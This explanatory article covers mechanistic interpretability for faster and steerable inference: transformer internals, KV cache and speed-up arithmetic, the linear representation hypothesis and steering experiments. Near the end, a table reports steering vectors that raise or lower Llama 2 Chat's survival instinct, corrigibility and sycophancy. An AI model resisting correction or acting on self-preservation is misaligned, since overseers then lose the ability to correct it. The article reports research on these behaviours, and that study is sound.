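# Using mechanistic interpretability to speed up and steer language model inference

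## How a language model runs, and how researchers look inside it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that works out what the parts of a neural network do and how they combine to produce its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Much of the field has pursued understanding for its own sake, but more recently researchers have tried to apply the findings. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects more than 200 of these applied papers.

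Research on mechanistic interpretability suggests two ways to improve inference, the running of a finished model to produce text. If researchers know which parts of a model contribute nothing to a given answer, engineers can leave those parts out and run the model faster or on less hardware. Researchers could also identify the internal numbers that represent, say, a refusal or a tone of voice, and change them while the model writes, which would change the answer without retraining. Whether either approach succeeds depends a good deal on how inference works.

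### From a token to a prediction

The language models discussed here are transformers. Software first splits the input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for "Colosseum", according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026). The running example here is a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights that Meta described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

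A lookup table maps each token to its embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to. The model has 32 layers, each with an attention block followed by an MLP block.

An attention head copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. It computes a query from the current token's residual stream, and a key and a value from the stream of every token so far. In Llama-3.1-8B, each of these is a list of 128 numbers. The dot product of the query with each key, divided by √128, gives each token a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results, and an output matrix turns the sum back into 4,096 numbers. Elhage and colleagues stressed that the queries and keys, which determine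 where information comes from, can be separated from the values and output matrix, which determine what the head copies. A mask hides later tokens, so they can't affect a token's activations (the numbers that the model computes while processing it).

The MLP block works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons uses the residual stream to compute a single number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the stream. In Llama models the activation is a product of two factors and can be negative, in which case the neuron subtracts its vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whose negative activations promote the token "John" both for a prompt about the password cracker John the Ripper and for a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel.

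After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream by an "unembedding" matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which the software uses to pick the next token.

Leaving aside a rescaling step before each block, a whole layer comes down to one line:

x(l+1) = x(l) + Attention(x(l)) + MLP(x(l) + Attention(x(l)))

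Here x(l) is the residual stream as it enters layer l. Each layer only adds to the stream, so after all 32 layers it is the sum of the embedding, the outputs of 1,024 heads (32 in each layer) and the contribution of every neuron. A logit is the dot product of that sum with a fixed vector. Because dot products distribute over addition, the logit splits into one term each for the embedding, each head and each neuron.

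Because the terms are added together, a researcher can measure one term's contribution, remove it or add a new one. If "Paris" has a final logit of 14 and the term for one head is 3, the researcher can credit that head with 3 of the 14. To remove the head, the researcher subtracts its output from the sum. To add a new term, the researcher replaces x(l) with x(l) + αv, where v is a steering vector and α is the steering strength. The later layers then process the new sum as they would any other.

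This accounting covers only direct contributions. Later heads and neurons take their inputs from the stream and respond to them nonlinearly, so removing one term changes many of the others. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and neurons erase what earlier parts have written, so a large contribution from layer 5 may be gone by layer 20. The rescaling step complicates the accounting slightly too, because the scaling factor depends on the whole stream. Researchers therefore need experiments to measure the full effect of a head or neuron.

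### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Inference has two phases. In prefill the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, and each layer stores the keys and values of every token. In decode it writes the answer one token at a time: the newest token passes through all the layers, its queries meet the stored keys of everything before it, and its own keys and values join the store. This store is the KV cache. It works because of the mask, since later tokens cannot change the keys and values of earlier ones. (A researcher who alters activations in the middle of a prompt does change them, in every layer above the alteration, and this complicates life for serving engines, the software that runs one model for many users.)

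During prefill, the chip fetches a weight from memory and uses it for every token of the prompt, so arithmetic limits the speed. When decoding a single request, it uses each fetched weight for only one token. If each weight takes two bytes, the chip does one multiplication and one addition for every two bytes fetched, or one operation per byte, and the arithmetic units are mostly idle while data arrives from memory. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) measured both phases for Llama-3-8B on Nvidia's A100 chips. The MLP blocks performed about 95 operations per byte in prefill and about 8 in decode. The decode figure was above one because the experiment ran several requests together and used each fetched weight for more than one of them.

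Besides the weights, every decode step must reread the KV cache. Its size for Llama-3.1-8B follows from the design of the model:

32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB per token

The model accepts up to 131,072 tokens, so a full cache takes 16 GiB. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) lists this cache as 17.2 GB in decimal units, compared with 16 GB for the weights. The formula uses 8 because the 32 query heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B share keys and values in groups of four. Without this sharing, a full cache would take 64 GiB.

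At 4,096 tokens, the cache occupies 512 MiB, and nearly all the memory traffic for a single user comes from reading the weights. Serving many users at once increases the cache's share of that traffic. As *Exploring the Potential of Ultra-Low-Bit Inference on LLM Accelerators* (2026) explains, requests in a batch share each read of the weights, but each request keeps its own cache. The caches of thirty-two users with 4,096 tokens each fill 16 GiB, as much as the cache of one user with the longest possible prompt. *PAT* (2025) reports that attention during decode takes up to 53% of total latency for models of this size.

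The A100 reads about two terabytes per second from memory, so it needs roughly 8 milliseconds to read the weights once. This limits a single user to about 125 tokens per second, or about 60 if the GPU must also reread a full cache. Prefill takes far less time per token. Wang and colleagues measured about 0.03 milliseconds for each prompt token of Llama-3-8B. In an energy test on one A100, they found that each generated token used about 1.72 joules, whereas lengthening the prompt from 16 to 2,048 tokens left the total near 440 joules.

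Skipping a layer or a set of neurons can speed up inference because the chip has fewer weights to read. Discarding old tokens from the cache also leaves less to read, which matters when contexts are long or there are many users. Adding a steering vector reduces neither the weights nor the cache, so steering can save money only if it shortens the answer or replaces something more expensive.

### Reading activations and writing to them

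The research tools either read a model's activations or change them. According to Lincroft and colleagues, researchers can learn what a model represents by reading its activations and what it uses by changing them.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on labelled examples to read some property from a model's activations, such as whether a prompt asks for something harmful. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain this information, but the model may not use it.

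The logit lens also reads a model's internal state, and it needs no training. It applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream of a middle layer, as if that layer were the last. In one of Lincroft and colleagues' examples, applying the lens to the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" in a prompt about the Eiffel Tower ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. The lens can work poorly in early layers. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21, but the trained version introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) did.

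Many neurons are hard to interpret because they fire on several unrelated inputs. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap slightly. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are meant to address this problem. An SAE is a second network that rebuilds an activation vector x from a much longer list a, whose entries are mostly zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖a‖₁, where x̂ is the rebuilt vector and the second term penalises active entries. Each entry of a has its own direction, called a feature, which researchers label by looking at the texts that activate it. Zhang and colleagues report that an SAE typically has 16 to 128 times as many features as the model has dimensions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the lower figure means 65,536 features and an encoder with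 268 million weights for a single layer, so running the SAE beside the model takes substantial extra memory and computation.

Researchers now disagree about whether SAEs are necessary. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that explanations built from ordinary MLP neurons can be as sparse as those built from SAE features. Shone and Dunlap studied what neurons add to the residual stream, rather than what makes them fire, and found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* goes furthest, arguing that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. In response, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to leave their predictions almost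 unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the largest still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest. It may well be possible to interpret a single neuron but not to follow the whole computation, because it uses so many.

The simplest way to change activations is ablation, in which a researcher switches a component off, or replaces its output with an average, and sees what changes. Activation patching is more selective. The researcher runs "The Eiffel Tower is in", saves the activations, then runs "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one activation with the corresponding saved one. If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", that activation carried the information that separates the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists four other names for this family of techniques,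 including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

With enough such experiments, researchers can assemble a circuit, a set of connected components that carries out a particular task. The standard check is to ablate everything outside the circuit and see whether the behaviour survives. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) point out in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that patching one component at a time generally cannot show whether a head's effect stays the same once another head has changed. Anyone who alters several components at once relies on that effect staying the same. Kadu and colleagues tested one connection in a well-known circuit of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model, by changing an upstream head and measuring the downstream head's effect again. In the median run, the effect shifted by only 2.62% of its typical size. This is reassuring, but it covers one connection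 in a small model, and they call the result exploratory.

Researchers can control a model with the same operations they use to study it. Zhang and colleagues observe, for example, that an ablation used to diagnose a cause is the same operation as one used to suppress a behaviour, and that only the purpose differs. These operations do not by themselves make the model faster. Multiplying a head's output by zero can show that the model works without that head, but the chip still loads the head's weights and does the calculations. Saving time requires software that skips this work.

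### Did the gain need the mechanism?

Causal experiments take a lot of compute, since each component needs a separate pass through the model. Magnitude scoring needs only one pass to rank all the components by the size of their outputs, and it keeps the largest. Zhang and colleagues call this a lightweight heuristic, because a later layer may cancel the effect of a large activation. They still list it among the methods of mechanistic interpretability, but by that definition almost any rule for trimming a network would count as a success for the field. A stricter and more informative test for every result that follows is whether the gain needed the mechanistic finding, or whether a magnitude score, a prompt or fine-tuning (further training on examples of the desired behaviour) would have done as well.

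Prompting is a strong alternative to steering. A 500-token instruction adds 62.5 MiB to the cache of Llama-3.1-8B, which the chip rereads at every step, but this increases the data it reads by less than half a percent. A steering vector for one layer takes 8 KiB. This difference is too small to be a strong reason for choosing steering, so the reason has to be that steering changes behaviour that a prompt fails to change or changes less reliably. Fine-tuning doesn't have to add any computation or memory use during inference, but it requires training data and produces another set of weights to store.

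In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text, choosing them by what makes them fire and what they add to the residual stream. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity search and usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. In this test, knowing the mechanism was useful mainly when no labelled examples were available.

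## What theory predicts about steering and speed

Engineers can add a vector to the residual stream because the stream is a sum, but they need a further theory to predict how the model's behavior will change and whether doubling the vector will double the effect. Most work on steering uses the linear representation hypothesis, the view that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. The theory of speed is simpler and less disputed because it requires only arithmetic.

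### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis grew out of the finding that, in word embeddings, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Chris Olah broke the hypothesis into two working assumptions in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), and Hewitt (2026) quotes both in full in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. The first, "composition as addition", is that a model represents several concepts at once by adding their vectors, so feedback in an informal style is the "feedback" vector plus the "informal" vector. The second, "intensity as scaling", is that a vector's length represents the strength of the concept, or perhaps the model's confidence in it, so an ambiguous text that is probably about Monday gets a shorter Monday vector.

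Olah deliberately left out a third claim, that every concept has exactly one direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) had challenged it with concepts such as the days of the week, whose representations form a ring. A ring can still satisfy both assumptions if each point on it behaves like an ordinary direction. Anthropic thought most interpretability work could adapt to such cases with little change, but that researchers would have to go "back to the drawing board" if the two assumptions failed.

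Wendler (2024), in *Steering large language models*, derives steering from the hypothesis in a few lines. Suppose an activation vector is a weighted sum of concept vectors:

x = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ

Here fᵢ is the vector for concept i and cᵢ is how much of that concept is present. Steering towards concept 1 means adding αv, with v = f₁. This gives (c₁ + α)f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + cₙfₙ, so the amount of concept 1 rises by α and every other amount stays the same. If a later part of the model measures the concept by taking a dot product with some vector r, the measurement rises by α(r·v), so doubling α doubles the change.

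This is almost exactly right at the end of the last layer. Leaving aside the final rescaling, each logit is a dot product with the stream, so the gap between two logits changes in proportion to α. That gap is the logarithm of the odds between the two tokens. If "Paris" and "Rome" start out equally likely and each unit of steering widens the gap by 0.5, the probability of "Paris" rather than "Rome" is 73% at α = 2, 88% at α = 4 and 98% at α = 8. The probability levels off even though the log-odds grow steadily. The formal definition in *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) is weaker than proportionality, requiring only that adding a positive multiple of the concept's direction makes the concept more probable.

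Theory also gives a reason to expect training to produce such directions. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, in a simplified mathematical model where hidden concepts generate the text, a network trained to predict the next token represents those concepts linearly. Roughly, softmax makes log-odds a linear function of the activations, so a concept that shifts the log-odds by the same amount in every context must correspond to a constant shift in the activations. Simulations agreed with the proof, but real text may not follow the simplified model.

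The argument is weaker in the middle of the network, where engineers usually steer. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* considers how adding a vector v at one layer changes the stream at a much later one. The later change differs from v because the blocks in between respond nonlinearly. The rescaling step alone is enough to make the response nonlinear. If the stream has length 10 and the steering vector is perpendicular to it with the same length, the sum has length 14.1, and rescaling shrinks the original content to 71% of its length. A perpendicular steering vector of length 30 shrinks it to 32%. Strong steering therefore drowns out the rest of the stream, including whatever the model needs to write a coherent sentence.

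When a steering vector v is added to the activations with a small strength α, the logits change by about αJv, where the matrix J gives the rate at which each logit changes with each activation. The error in this approximation grows with α², so theory predicts a proportional response to weak steering but very little about strong steering.

### Hewitt's counterexamples

Hewitt, a computer scientist at Columbia University, constructed cases in common language models that break both of Olah's assumptions. Hewitt learned steering vectors by gradient descent, using training that raised the probability of example responses showing the desired behaviour and penalised other changes to the model's predictions. One task was to write with negative sentiment, for instance when asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. Another language model judged the responses' sentiment.

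In one experiment, Hewitt learned a single direction v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄, such that adding αᵢv steers the model towards task i and none of the others. An engineer who increased the strength from one of these values to a larger one would therefore get a different behaviour rather than more of the same one.

Hewitt's other experiment used two vectors that each steer the model well towards their own task, but whose sum selectively steers it towards an unrelated third task. If adding vectors simply combined their effects, the sum would produce both of the original behaviours. *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours* (2024) had predicted a milder problem, interference, in which combining a direction for truthfulness with one for love would weaken both.

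Such results are possible because the layers after the intervention are nonlinear. Four points on a line are four different inputs to those layers, and the corresponding outputs need not lie on a line. Training can adjust every entry of the vector to search for a line with four points that produce useful outputs.

Because of this freedom, one could also object that the vectors are unnatural. Hewitt trained them to have these properties, whereas a difference in means or an SAE feature comes from activations that the model produces by itself. The hypothesis might therefore hold for natural directions and fail only for contrived ones. Hewitt sees no reason to call the usual vectors more natural. An average of activations in thousands of dimensions is odd too, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while keeping the text fluent. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define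 naturalness and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt allows that such a definition may exist.

The objection still has some force. The experiments prove that some directions don't behave linearly, but not how common they are, and Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear. There is also evidence that the vectors a model writes for itself have stable structure. When Shone and Dunlap moved the outputs of neurons to other layers, an output kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. But an engineer who steers a model can choose vectors and strengths that the model would never produce, and the hypothesis guarantees nothing about those. A vector that has passed its tests at α = 2 still needs testing at α = 4, and two vectors that work separately need testing together.

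### Different vectors, same behaviour

Even when a vector works as intended, its success may reveal little about the model. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour cannot single out one vector as the model's own representation of a concept. Their proof starts from the local approximation above. Suppose that J maps some vector w to zero, so that a small step along w changes no logit. Then

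J(v + w) = Jv + Jw = Jv

and v + w steers exactly as v does. So does v plus any multiple of w, which gives infinitely many vectors with the same effect.

The proof is sound for a fixed J, but J depends on the prompt. Two vectors are equivalent on every prompt only if w has no effect on any of them, which is a much stronger condition. J can also have full rank, since a model has far more possible tokens than activations in its stream, and then every nonzero w has some effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath rely on the observation that many directions have very small effects, so the equivalence is approximate.

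They tested it on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with five traits, such as formality and politeness. For each trait, they computed a difference in means from 50 pairs of prompts and applied it at the middle layer. They then added a random perpendicular vector of length one and used automatic classifiers to compare how strongly the outputs showed the trait with and without it. The average difference was 0.119 standard deviations for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen, both below the conventional 0.2 threshold for a negligible effect.

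In the same paper, though, adding a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector moved the logits a lot. For formality on Llama, steering shifted them by a distance of 119, and the perpendicular vector by a further 64. The classifiers did not detect most of this because they measured only one trait. In a test across topics and genres, the difference in trait scores reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers. They also estimated the number of inert directions from how activations vary over 200 prompts, without checking that the directions with little natural variation are the ones that barely affect the logits.

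Their most surprising comparison is between two ways of extracting a sentiment vector from the same prompts. On Llama, the difference in means and the direction of greatest variation had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in substantially opposite directions, yet the outputs differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. If the part of the second vector perpendicular to the first had no effect, the second would have pushed sentiment the other way. Either the perpendicular part did some of the steering, or neither vector had much effect.

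The forum post *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* describes experiments on Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose residual stream has 2,048 dimensions. The method found 1,558 mutually perpendicular vectors associated with writing code before the remaining ones shrank towards zero. The model might answer "How can I build a bomb?" with a program when one of these vectors is added.

This result is compatible with a single "code" direction. Suppose that the model's tendency to write code depends on the component of its activations along a unit vector g. That vector can have a dot product of 1/√1,558, or about 0.025, with all 1,558 vectors at once. Any of them would then trigger the behaviour if it were about 39 times as long as the step needed along g itself. A large family of working vectors therefore doesn't refute linearity, but it does mean that finding a vector that works is weak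 evidence of having found g.

In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested whether steering vectors correspond to SAE features. If a steering vector encodes a concept, decomposing it with an SAE should surface the feature for that concept. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of Gemma-2-2B-IT, the matching feature appeared among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, which was no better than chance. Poor or badly labelled SAE features could partly explain this result, but it does not support the usual interpretation of steering vectors as concepts.

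*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) suggests a way to make sense of these disagreements. It argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Treating all vectors with the same effect as one is enough for someone who only wants to control outputs, but not for someone who wants to know how the model computes politeness. Venkatesh and Kurapath similarly say that their result limits what steering reveals about a model, not how useful steering is. A steering vector's success is therefore not by itself evidence that the gain came from understanding the mechanism.

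### How much time a shortcut can save

Suppose that a model takes time T to answer, and that a shortcut removes a fraction f of that time. The new time is (1 − f)T, so the speed-up is at most

T / ((1 − f)T) = 1 / (1 − f)

Skipping 8 of a model's 32 equal layers removes no more than a quarter of the running time, so the model becomes at most 1.33 times as fast. To double the speed, a method must remove half the running time.

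Layers do not account for all of the time. In Llama-3.1-8B each layer has about 218 million weights, and the unembedding matrix adds another 525 million, so the chip reads about 7.5 billion weights for each token. (The embedding table makes up the rest of the 8 billion, but the model only looks up one row of it.) For one user with a short context, reading weights takes nearly all the time, and the bound follows from the share of weights that a method leaves out:

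| Left out of Llama-3.1-8B | Share of weights read | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 32 layers | 23% | 1.30 times |
| A quarter of the attention heads in every layer, with their keys and values | 4.5% | 1.05 times |
| Half of the MLP neurons in every layer | 38% | 1.60 times |

Removing heads saves little here because the MLP blocks hold three quarters of the weights. Removing heads matters more with long contexts, where the KV cache is large.

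Deciding what to leave out also takes time. If the decision takes a fraction g of the original time, the bound on speedup falls to 1/(1 − f + g). The SAE encoder described earlier has more weights than the layer it would examine, so running it to decide whether to skip that layer would take more computation than running the layer.

The bound applies to running time, and fewer operations don't always mean less time. During decode, the time per token is roughly the operations divided by the chip's arithmetic speed or the bytes read divided by its memory speed, whichever is larger. An 8B model needs about 16 billion operations per token, which take about 0.05 milliseconds on an A100 performing about 300 trillion operations per second at this precision. Reading the weights takes 8 milliseconds. For a single user, halving the operations while reading the same bytes therefore leaves the time per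 token at 8 milliseconds, while halving the bytes reduces it to 4.

The number of operations starts to affect speed in prefill and in very large batches. Each user in a batch adds 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic but shares the reading of the weights, so arithmetic takes as long as reading at around 150 users. Batching also weakens methods that choose different neurons for different tokens. If each of 32 users needed a random quarter of the neurons, together they would need nearly all of them, and the chip would have to read almost every neuron's weights. Real choices overlap more than random ones, so some of the saving could remain.

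Writing fewer tokens shortens decoding on any chip and at any batch size, because each token takes a full pass through the model. Cutting an answer from 500 tokens to 300 removes 40% of the decoding time, a 1.67x speed-up. Shortening the prompt rarely helps much. At the speed measured for Llama-3-8B, reading 2,000 prompt tokens takes about 60 milliseconds, while writing 500 tokens takes 4 seconds. Even if reading the prompt took no time, the whole response would be only 1.5% faster.

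These effects multiply, so a loss in one can cancel a gain in another. A model that skips 8 layers might generate each token 1.30 times as fast, but if the damage makes its answers 30% longer, the user waits just as long, even though tokens per second has increased.

### What steering itself costs

Adding one steering vector at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B takes 4,096 additions per token, if the software has already multiplied the vector by its strength. This is about one four-millionth of the 16 billion operations the model performs per token.

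A 200-token instruction uses more memory and compute than a steering vector. It occupies 25 MiB of KV cache, 3,200 times the vector's 8 KiB. Rereading that cache adds about 13 microseconds to a step that takes 8 milliseconds, and the instruction adds about 105 million operations per token.

A low-rank adapter (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few parameters, lies between the two. It leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices, BA, whose inner dimension r is the rank. With r = 8 and a width of 4,096, the thin matrices together hold 65,536 numbers.

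| Method on Llama-3.1-8B | Extra operations per written token | Share of 16 billion | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering vector at one layer | 4,096 | 0.00003% | 8 KiB |
| Rank-8 adapter on one matrix | 131,072 | 0.0008% | 128 KiB |
| Rank-8 adapter on one matrix in all 32 layers | 4.2 million | 0.03% | 4 MiB |
| 200-token instruction | 105 million | 0.7% | 25 MiB |

The overheads differ greatly between rows, but all of them are small. Zhengxuan Wu (2025) made this point in *On representation steering* against researchers who recommend steering for its low overhead. For a typical model with 7 billion weights and a total context of 4,096 tokens, Wu calculated that a steering vector adds 0.00019% to the computation, a rank-8 adapter 0.003% and a 100-token prompt 0.06%. The vector takes up about 0.02% as much memory as the KV cache, the adapter 0.39% and the prompt roughly 2.5%. Representation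 fine-tuning (ReFT) applies low-rank edits only to the activations of the user's prompt, so it takes as much memory as the adapter but adds no computation for each newly generated token.

Wu's figures are reliable only as rough orders of magnitude. For a 400-token prompt in a context of 16,384 tokens, the table gives an overhead of 0.06%, the text 0.001%, and the formula about 0.11%. The formulas leave out the MLP blocks, which perform most of the operations, and count only the keys and values of a single small head per layer. Llama-3.1-8B stores 16 times as many numbers per token as the formulas count, so a steering vector takes up an even smaller share of its cache. Correcting these errors does not change Wu's conclusion.

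Operation counts of this kind also leave out most of what could make steering slow or laborious in practice, including the time to start an extra step on the chip, the difficulty of applying different vectors to different users in the same batch, and the work of finding a vector and testing it at several strengths. Prompts also have an advantage the counts omit, because a serving engine can process a shared instruction once and reuse its cache for every user. Wu did not measure speed, and only throughput measurements can show how much these factors matter.

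Engineers can sometimes remove the running cost altogether by building the change into the weights. Once they have added BA to W, an adapter costs nothing extra to run, although every user of that copy of the model then gets the same behaviour. The same trick works for some kinds of steering. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, analysed a case in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved the mathematics of the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B by editing its MLP output matrices without training. They showed that the edit was a form of steering. If the new matrix is W + vsᵀ, then for an input h it gives

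(W + vsᵀ)h = Wh + (s·h)v

The edited matrix's output is the old output plus a steering vector v, scaled by s·h, which depends on what the model is currently processing. The matrix stays the same size, so the steered model needs exactly as many operations and bytes per token as the original.

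## Experiments that steer with one direction

Most steering experiments add a single vector to the residual stream. Most researchers compute this vector as the difference between the model's mean activations on two contrasting sets of texts, so they don't need to know which heads or neurons produce the behaviour. The method relies on the later layers responding to the vector's direction.

### The difference-in-means recipe

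An engineer who wants a model to write more formally would take these steps:

1. Collect pairs of texts that differ in formality and in as little else as possible, such as a formal and a casual answer to the same question.
2. Run the model on every text and record the residual stream at one layer, either at the last token or as an average over the answer.
3. Average the formal activations, average the casual ones, and subtract the second average from the first. This gives the steering vector v.
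4. Try several layers and several strengths α on prompts that played no part in the first three steps. Keep the combination that makes the answers most formal without making them less fluent.
5. Add αv to the stream at the chosen layer for every token the model writes.

Measuring the final effect requires a third set of prompts, because the chosen layer and strength will look slightly better on the prompts used to choose them than on new ones.

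Suppose that the stream held only two numbers. Three formal texts give the activations (3, 6), (4, 4) and (5, 5), whose average is (4, 5). Three casual texts give (0, 2), (1, 0) and (2, 1), whose average is (1, 1). The steering vector is therefore

v = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4)

The steering vector (3, 4) has length 5. If a new token has the activation (2, 1), steering with α = 1 changes it to (5, 5), which is the activation of one of the formal texts. Steering with α = 2 changes it to (8, 9), which is far from the activations of all six texts.

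To measure how far a token already lies along this direction, the engineer takes the dot product of its activation with u = v/5 = (0.6, 0.8). The new token scores 2 before steering and 7 after it, and the formal texts score 6.4 on average. Another token at (4, 4) scores 5.6 without any steering, so it is already nearly as formal as the examples. Adding v pushes it to 10.6. Later experiments avoid this overshoot by adding a different amount to each token:

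| Rule | Amount added to the token at 2 | Amount added to the token at 5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Add v to every token | 5 | 5 |
| Move every token to the formal average of 6.4 | 4.4 | 0.8 |
| Raise tokens below 5 to 5 and leave the rest alone | 3 | 0 |

### The founding experiments

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) steered models using only one pair of prompts. Their method, Activation Addition, runs the model on two short texts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtracts one set of activations from the other, and adds the resulting vector to the activations at the start of the user's prompt. They first tested it on GPT-2-XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion weights. A vector for weddings raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer. The same vector had almost no effect on how well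 the model completed factual sentences.

A later revision of the paper added newer models, on which steering had smaller effects. On 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke offensive text, steering lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 for OPT, a model with 6.7 billion weights, and from 0.114 to 0.108 for Llama 3 8B. In another test, the models had to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. Llama 3 did so 66.9% of the time with steering and 41.7% without it, but steering made the text much less fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is according to another model, rose from 6.1 to 15.2. Turner and colleagues disclosed that, for their showcase examples, they printed the best of three completions for each of 11 vectors and left out a twelfth vector whose completions were unimpressive. The examples therefore overstate how well the method works, though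 the measured rates don't depend on them.

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) steered individual attention heads rather than the whole residual stream. They used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and trained a probe on each head of LLaMA-7B to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time. They then shifted the outputs of the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, moving each towards its average on true answers. They chose a shift of 15 standard deviations.

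The main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, so a model can't do well by declining to answer. Steering raised this score from 32.5% to 65.1% for Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, and raised the share of true answers by almost the same amount. For Vicuna, a similar model, true answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6% but the combined score rose only from 51.5% to 74.0%, which implies that the informative share fell from about 93% to 84%. At higher steering strengths, LLaMA-7B replied "I have no comment" more often.

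The most useful part of the paper is its comparison of directions on LLaMA-7B:

| What Li and colleagues added | True and informative |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.5% |
| A random direction | 31.2% |
| The direction the probe uses to separate true from false | 34.8% |
| The difference in means | 42.3% |

As a control, a random direction with the same nominal strength as the difference in means produced almost no improvement, so the gain came from the difference-in-means direction and not from disturbing the model in general. The probe direction in the third row was the best at detecting true answers but poor at producing them, so a direction that works well for a probe may not work well for steering.

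When Li and colleagues steered every head instead of a selected subset, their best score was only 35.4%. Knowing roughly where the model processes truthfulness therefore improved the result, even though the probes do not explain what the heads do. Engineers can also build this intervention into the weights by storing its one constant vector per layer in the model's bias terms.

The direction that causes this effect may also affect things other than truthfulness. Other directions also carry information about truth, since a second probe that Li and colleagues trained on directions perpendicular to the first still beat chance. They also tested the intervention on three other question sets without retuning it. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. The intervention therefore also helps with ordinary factual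 questions, but much less than with the misconceptions for which they tuned it.

In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) brought Activation Addition close to the method described above. They used hundreds of prompt pairs instead of one, which makes the average less noisy. The two prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. They recorded the activations at that letter, averaged the difference between the two prompts over all pairs, and added the result at every token after the user's prompt.

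They tried seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat with 7 and 13 billion weights. The table gives the average probability that the 13B model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour, over 50 questions that they hadn't used to compute the vector:

| Behaviour | Strength −1 | No steering | Strength +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility (accepting changes to itself) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
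| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

The sycophancy vector failed when added, making sycophantic answers slightly less likely instead of more likely. The other effects are large but may be a little inflated because Panickssery and colleagues picked the best layer by its effect on the test questions.

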